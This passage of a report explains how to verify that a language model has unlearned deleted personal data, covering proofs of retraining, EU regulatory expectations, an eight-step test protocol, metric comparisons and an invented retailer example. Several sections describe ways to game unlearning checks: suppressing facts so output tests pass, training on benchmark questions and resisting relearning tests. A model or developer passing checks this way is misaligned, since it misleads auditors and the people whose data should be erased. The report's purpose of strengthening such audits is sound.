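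Such a proof shows that a computation was carried out as stated, but the provider may still have chosen batches that favour it. Wang and colleagues therefore select the batches using a publicly verifiable source of randomness. Random selection does not help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted record, because a batch containing the copy has much the same effect as one containing the original. For that case they require a further proof, which measures how similar each record's effect is to that of the deleted record and flags those that are too similar. A flagged record may belong to someone who never asked for its deletion, so what to do about it is a policy question.

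The provider has to run the full retraining and then produce the proof. With this kind of cryptography, a proof is usually quick to check but takes far more computation to produce than the work it covers. For a large language model, retraining alone takes too much computation to be realistic for individual deletion requests. Wang and colleagues say their technique extends to sharded training, which would reduce that computation. Alternatively, trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor, can run the retraining and sign a statement of what it did, but the verifier then has to trust the manufacturer, and the provider can again choose the batches.

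A developer could also prove that it ran one of the unlearning methods that take less compute. Even a flawless proof would establish very little by itself about whether the information stays removed. In experiments, for example, four-bit compression has largely undone unlearning done with NPO.

A proof about a new model also doesn't show that customers are using it. Zhang and colleagues assume that a verifier can match the deployed model to the one in the retraining record, because verification would otherwise be pointless. The provider could also keep a private copy of the old model, and if it ever published the weights, other people would have copies too.

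### What European data protection authorities ask for

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024, which addresses when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous but does not prescribe how to prove that a deletion worked. For a model to be anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in its training set or obtain such data through queries, even unintentionally. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities decide case by case and can consider the developer's documentation and its tests against known attacks.

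This is close to the strictest of the three meanings of "forgotten", in which nobody can recover the information using a stated set of methods. Here the set is whatever people are reasonably likely to try. For a model with published weights, that would plausibly include fine-tuning and compression, which are inexpensive and common.

A certificate with a small ε would be very good evidence about the records it covers, because it limits extraction by every means, likely or not. However, the opinion does not set an acceptable ε. It also concerns everyone whose data trained the model, so a certificate for one person's records could not make the whole model anonymous. Proof of retraining could not do so either, although it would help a developer show that it had acted on a request.

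Testing addresses extraction more directly, and for large language models it is the only one of these kinds of evidence that developers can realistically produce today. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) claims that approximate methods without formal guarantees fall short of the right to be forgotten. The opinion does not support this as a general rule, since it allows developers to use test results to argue that extraction is unlikely, but it does not establish that passing those tests would satisfy a person's request for erasure.

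## A test protocol put together from these cases

Testing is usually the only evidence of removal that the developer of a large language model can offer, but each test described so far leaves something out. Gupta and colleagues attacked unlearned models without attacking a reference model, for example, while the cTOFU experiments had a reference model but no attacks. A protocol that combined the better parts would have eight steps:

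1. State the claim: which facts it covers, who might try to recover them, with what access and how many attempts, and how much better than a reference model the unlearned model may do (the tolerance).
2. Write the test questions and keep them from whoever does the unlearning.
3. Prepare three models for comparison: the original, a reference model, and a model that only suppresses the facts.
4. Fix the scoring, sample sizes and thresholds in writing.
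5. Run the checks on all four models, starting with the cheapest.
6. Class each check as passed, failed or inconclusive by a rule fixed in advance.
7. List the changes that void the result.
8. Write a final statement that claims no more than the checks covered.

### What to keep from the developer

The developer needs the forget set to remove it from the model, so the verifier cannot keep those facts secret from the developer. The verifier can still hide the wording and languages of its questions, any hostile prompts, and which facts it will use in the test where the model is retaught part of the removed material. If the verifier publishes a hash of the question list before receiving the model, others can later confirm that it did not pick questions to suit the result.

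Keeping the test questions secret is not enough if the verifier looks only at outputs. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) showed with image classifiers that a provider can pass output-based checks while leaving the model's internal representations unchanged. The hidden list should also include questions about similar facts that the model is meant to keep. If the model does equally badly on those, unlearning has probably damaged it in general.

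### A score that can tell the models apart

A verifier needs a score that is high for models that hold the facts and low for models that do not. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how well 12 scores do this. They trained 30 small Llama models on the facts in TOFU's 400-question forget set, presented as biographies, questions or paraphrases, and another 30 on similar data without those facts. A score's faithfulness is the probability that it is higher for a random model from the first group than for one from the second, so 0.5 is chance level.

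They then took roughly 400 unlearned models and measured how each score changed after compression to four bits and after fine-tuning on the forget set:

compression robustness = min(score before ÷ score after, 1)

relearning robustness = min(rise in the reference model's score ÷ rise in the unlearned model's score, 1).

A score that doubles after compression gets 0.5, because it failed to detect information that compression brought out. The paper labels "before" and "after" the other way round, which must be a mistake, since that would give full marks to a score that rose sharply after compression. The table shows five of the 12 scores. Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest.

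| Score | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE with hostile prompts | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The truth ratio, on which TOFU's forget quality is based, separated the two groups best but had the second-lowest robustness to relearning of the 12 metrics. Dorna and colleagues conclude that extraction strength is the most reliable metric overall.

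The faithfulness figures come from 60 models that had either learned the facts or never seen them. None held the facts in suppressed form, which is the hard case for verification. The robustness tests use unlearned models, but nobody knows which of those still held the facts. The verifier therefore has to make its own suppressed model to find out which checks would miss one. It could train the original model to refuse the relevant questions, or use a student model that starts from the original weights, like the one Lee and colleagues made.

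The ranking of scores also depends on the kind of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 13 scores on models that handle both images and text. BLEU, another measure of overlap in wording, ranked best overall. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test behind forget quality had the highest faithfulness but was less robust. A verifier should therefore repeat the comparison on the type of model and facts that the claim concerns.

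An unlearned model should match the reference model's score on each of these tests, not score zero. When Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods, the model treated with gradient difference scored 0.97 for forgetting (higher means less knowledge), while the reference model scored 0.31. The treated model also had a privacy score of 0.003 out of 1, because this overshoot made it behave so unlike a model that had never seen the data.

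### From cheap checks to costly ones

For the fifth step, a verifier can follow the three levels that Lizzo and Heck propose. The first uses the benchmark's own questions, where most current evaluations stop. The second changes the form of the questions, and the third deliberately tries to recover the removed information. Lizzo and Heck recommend that every benchmark report which access paths it has tried, and say the right paths depend on the privacy claim. They also cite earlier work in which models passed the first two levels and failed the third, so passing one level doesn't show that a model will pass the next.

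The levels are ordered by severity, which doesn't quite match the effort they take. Compressing a model to four bits takes no training, so a verifier can do it early if anyone will run the compressed version. Relearning takes longer because a fair test requires trying many training settings. Inspecting the model's internals comes last because it requires specialists and finding nothing proves little. Proof that the developer ran a stated procedure can accompany the test results but does not replace them.

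A verifier can base the prompt-based part on *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its auditing framework has three datasets, six unlearning methods and five prompt strategies, which range from instructions to obey the user to automated searches for effective text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues score replies with ROUGE. They trained a Llama 3 model to refuse questions about 30 famous people. It scored 0.456 on plain questions and 0.805 with an added instruction to obey, slightly above the 0.794 it scored before unlearning. But on TOFU, the most successful strategy raised the score of a model that had unlearned the largest forget set with NPO only from 0.128 to 0.194.

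One of their examples shows why a test should ask questions in both directions. A model that had unlearned Harry Potter denied that the headmaster of Hogwarts existed, but when asked who Albus Dumbledore was, it replied that he was the headmaster of Hogwarts.

The framework also shows why the quick checks should come first. On plain questions about the famous people, Llama 3 models unlearned with NPO scored about 0.87, higher than the original. By this measure they had forgotten nothing, so a verifier could have stopped there without trying any attacks. However, the question sets are too small for a certificate. The audit used 35 questions on Harry Potter and 16 or 80 on TOFU, and it had no reference model.

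### How well verifiers do when they work blind

An outside verifier often has nothing to compare the unlearned model with. Berta and Cerquitelli point out in *Eraserhead at SVELA* that evaluators rarely have the training data, the details of the unlearning procedure or a retrained model. Their paper describes an entry in a competition that tested verifiers in roughly this position. Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2026) report on the competition in *SVELA at EVALITA 2026*.

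The organisers fine-tuned Llama models with one and three billion parameters on biographies of invented actors, each with 20 facts, in Italian, Spanish, French and German. They then applied one of five unlearning methods. In the first task, verifiers had to label each actor as retained, forgotten or never seen. In the second, they had to label single facts, and one actor's facts could have different labels. Teams could practise on public models and labelled examples before submitting code, which the organisers also ran on hidden models without disclosing the unlearning methods in advance.

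Each label's score is F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is the share of the verifier's uses of that label that are correct, and R is the share of the label's true cases that the verifier finds. The final score is the average of the three F1 scores.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole actors, best entry | 0.343 | 0.356 |
| Single facts, best entry | 0.335 | 0.334 |
| Guessing in proportion | 0.333 | 0.333 |

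The organisers do not give the calculation in the last row. In the data, 64 per cent of cases were retained, 16 per cent forgotten and 20 per cent never seen. Guessing labels at random in those proportions gives each label a precision and recall equal to its share, so the three F1 scores are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.20, which average one third. No other way of guessing without looking at the model does better on average. The organisers compare the entries with a simple baseline that scored between 0.265 and 0.285, which makes the winner look more successful than it was.

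For single facts, the best entry therefore did no better than guessing. For whole actors on the larger model, it scored between 0.351 and 0.367 for all five unlearning methods, so it may have detected a weak signal.

Every entry had its highest F1 on the "retained" label, mostly because that label was so common. A verifier that always answers "retained" gets about 0.78 on it, and no entry did better. The scores therefore give little support to Savelli and colleagues' inference that retained knowledge is comparatively easy to identify.

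The winning entry also shows how a verifier's own tests can be misleading. *priyam_saha17 at SVELA* (2026) reports almost perfect results for whole actors on held-back labelled examples, but the official result was close to chance. Questions about the same actor may have appeared in both the training and held-back sets, in which case the system could have learned to recognise people instead of signs of forgetting. This would also fit its weaker results on held-back single facts, where knowing the actor does not determine the label.

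SVELA's task was harder than the one in this protocol. If unlearning worked perfectly, nobody could tell forgotten facts from facts the model had never seen, so some of the confusion may mean that the unlearning methods worked. That would not explain the confusion about retained facts. The submitted code received a model and questions, but no reference model and apparently no correct answers, so it had to rely on signals such as the model's confidence. A verifier who knows the answers can mark the replies. The results are a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to detect forgetting from one model's confidence patterns, and to insist on comparison models.

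### An invented claim from start to finish

This example is invented. A retailer fine-tunes an open model with eight billion parameters on its customer records so that staff can ask it about orders. Later, 20,000 former customers ask for their records to be deleted, and the developer makes the model unlearn them. Staff use a 16-bit version of the model, shop terminals run a four-bit version, and a partner firm with some of the same customers will receive the weights.

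The developer claims that none of these people can recover the former customers' home towns at a rate more than 5 percentage points above their rate with a reference model. The claim covers attempts that use up to 20 replies per question. It also covers fine-tuning on other former customers' towns, since the partner firm could do that.

The verifier draws 2,000 of the 20,000 people at random and writes the hidden questions. It makes the reference model by fine-tuning the open model again without the deleted records, and the suppressed model by training the original model to reply that it can't discuss these people. The answers are town names, so software can mark the replies without a judge model. A person checks a random sample of the marks.

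The verifier uses a standard approximation for the uncertainty in the difference between two rates:

margin = 2.58 × √([u(1 − u) + r(1 − r)] ÷ n),

where u and r are the recovery rates from the unlearned and reference models, and n is the number of facts. The factor 2.58 gives a 99 per cent interval. With five checks, the verifier can be at least 95 per cent confident that all five intervals are right. A check passes if its whole interval lies below 5 points, fails if the whole interval lies above 5, and is otherwise inconclusive.

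This calculation also sets the sample size. If both models name the right town at least once in 20 attempts for a quarter of the people, the margin is 3.5 points with 2,000 facts. It would be 7.9 points with 400 facts and 39 points with 16. Even with 400, a perfect copy of the reference model would usually get an inconclusive result.

The table gives the percentage of towns recovered.

| Check | Original | Suppressed | Unlearned | Reference | Excess (99% interval) | Result |
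|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, one reply | 91.0 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 | −1.2 to 2.0 | Pass |
| Reworded or in Spanish, one reply | 86.5 | 34.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 | −0.4 to 3.2 | Pass |
| Plain question, 20 replies | 98.2 | 2.1 | 24.0 | 22.9 | −2.4 to 4.6 | Pass |
| Plain question at four bits | 84.0 | 0.6 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 1.4 to 5.2 | Inconclusive |
| Half the towns taught back, other half tested | 92.0 | 88.0 | 38.0 | 5.0 | 28.7 to 37.3 | Fail |

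The unlearned model passed the 20-reply check even though it gave the right town for nearly a quarter of the people, because the reference model did almost the same by guessing. In the last check, the verifier fine-tuned all four models on 1,000 of the towns and tested them on the other 1,000, keeping members of each household in the same half. The unlearned model then recovered far more towns than guessing can explain, which means that many of them are still in its weights and the developer's claim is false.

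The suppressed model helps show how much each pass counts, because only rewording and relearning exposed it. A model that had merely learned to refuse would have passed the other three checks, so passing the second check is much better evidence against that kind of suppression than passing the first. On facts about current customers, the unlearned model scored 90 per cent and the reference model 91, so general damage is unlikely to explain the passes.

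The verifier can still report the narrower results, because it set the intervals to hold for all five checks together. A final statement might read:

> At 16 bits, checkpoint 7 gave former customers' home towns at most 5 percentage points more often, on average, than a reference model trained without their records. This limit applies to one reply to each English or Spanish test question, and to 20 replies to the plain English question. After fine-tuning on half of the sampled towns, checkpoint 7 gave 38 per cent of the other half, compared with 5 per cent for the reference model, so its weights still contain many of them. The four-bit test was inconclusive. The verifier did not test hostile prompts, other languages or other facts about these customers.

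The first check measures only an average across the 20,000 people. It does not rule out an excess of 2 points, which could mean that the model reveals the towns of 400 people every time and reveals nothing about the rest. Checking one person's record requires a separate test, with many replies to questions about that person.

On these results, the retailer has reasonable evidence for letting staff ask ordinary questions, but should not send the weights to the partner firm. The shop terminals need a larger test. If the four-bit rates stayed the same with 6,000 people, the interval would narrow to between 2.2 and 4.4 points and the check would pass. The verifier should have set the rule for extending the test at the start, because someone who keeps adding data until a check passes will eventually pass some bad models by luck.

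### When to test again

The result belongs to checkpoint 7, used in the ways that the statement lists. The verifier can say in advance which later changes void it:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Further training, merging or another deletion request | Every check, with a reference model updated in the same way |
| Compression to an untested precision | Every check that the claim needs at that precision |
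| New sampling settings, system prompt or search tool | All checks that question the deployed system |
| Access for new people, such as open publication of the weights | A new claim and the checks that suit it |

The old statement covers only the paths it lists, so a newly discovered attack does not make it untrue. But people should stop relying on it for protection against that attack.

Each retest needs fresh questions. The verifier should also publish how many versions the developer has submitted. If a bad model has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, a developer who submits ten slightly different bad models has about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

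### Who should run the checks, and what they cost

The developer has the easiest access to the model and the training data, but also the most to gain from a pass. An independent verifier is more credible, but it needs the deleted facts to write the questions. This creates another copy of any personal data that people asked to have erased, and a list of questions about hazardous knowledge is itself sensitive. As a compromise, the verifier could work inside the developer's systems, keep control of the questions and delete its copies afterwards.

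*TrustErase* (2026) divides the work among a verification authority, the providers that run the models and the users who request unlearning. The authority does the initial training and certifies that providers have applied the right unlearning configuration. This lets the authority observe the process closely, but the arrangement would be hard to set up for commercial language models, which companies train themselves.

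An authority also has to decide how often to inspect. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models deletion audits mathematically and finds that every inspection has at least some minimum chance of missing data that the provider did not delete. If each inspection misses the data 60 per cent of the time, five independent inspections all miss it about 8 per cent of the time, but they take five times the effort. Asking the same English questions five times would not count as five independent inspections if the information comes out only in Hindi, because every run would miss it.

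Asking the questions takes fairly little compute. In the invented example, the five checks need 47,000 short replies from each model, or 188,000 in all, though trying several training settings for relearning would add more. Making the reference model takes the most compute. The retailer could make one by repeating the fine-tuning, but testing the removal of facts learned in pretraining requires training a large model from scratch, unless a suitable filtered model already exists.

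A developer who has a reference model could deploy it instead, since it never learned the deleted records. The full protocol therefore makes most sense as a trial of an unlearning procedure. The developer trains a reference model once, for a trial batch of deletions, and runs only the cheaper checks on later batches. Those checks give weaker evidence, because the procedure may work less well on different data or on a model that has already had many deletions.

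Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test unlearning procedures more directly. In each run, they add a random half of the candidate batches to the training data, train a model, unlearn those batches, and try to tell from the final model which half they had added. The more often they guess correctly, the higher the lower bound they can put on ε, the measure used in certificates. On small photographs and Shakespeare's text, the bounds for methods with certificates were very low, consistent with their guarantees. For methods without certificates, the bound often exceeded 50, which means practically no protection in the worst case. The chance of wrongly rejecting a claim is known, but failing to reject a claim does not prove it. The test also requires repeated training and unlearning, which would take far too much computation for a large language model.

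### Developers who train for the test

Once a protocol is public, developers will tune their methods to pass it, whether or not they mean to cheat. RULE, for example, trained on TOFU's own test questions. A developer could also make a model resist the fine-tuning that relearning checks usually use.

The verifier can publish the types of check and the pass rule but keep the questions, languages and training settings secret. It can also choose some checks at random from a longer public list after the developer submits the model. Preparing for the whole list takes more work than preparing for five known checks, and some of that work would go into removing the facts properly.

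Comparing results on the announced and unannounced checks shows roughly how much the developer has fitted the model to the test. If the unlearned model scores 1 point above the reference model on announced paraphrases but 15 points above it on unannounced ones of similar difficulty, such fitting is likely. The verifier can use each set of unannounced questions only once, because a developer who learns which ones the model failed can train on them before the next submission.
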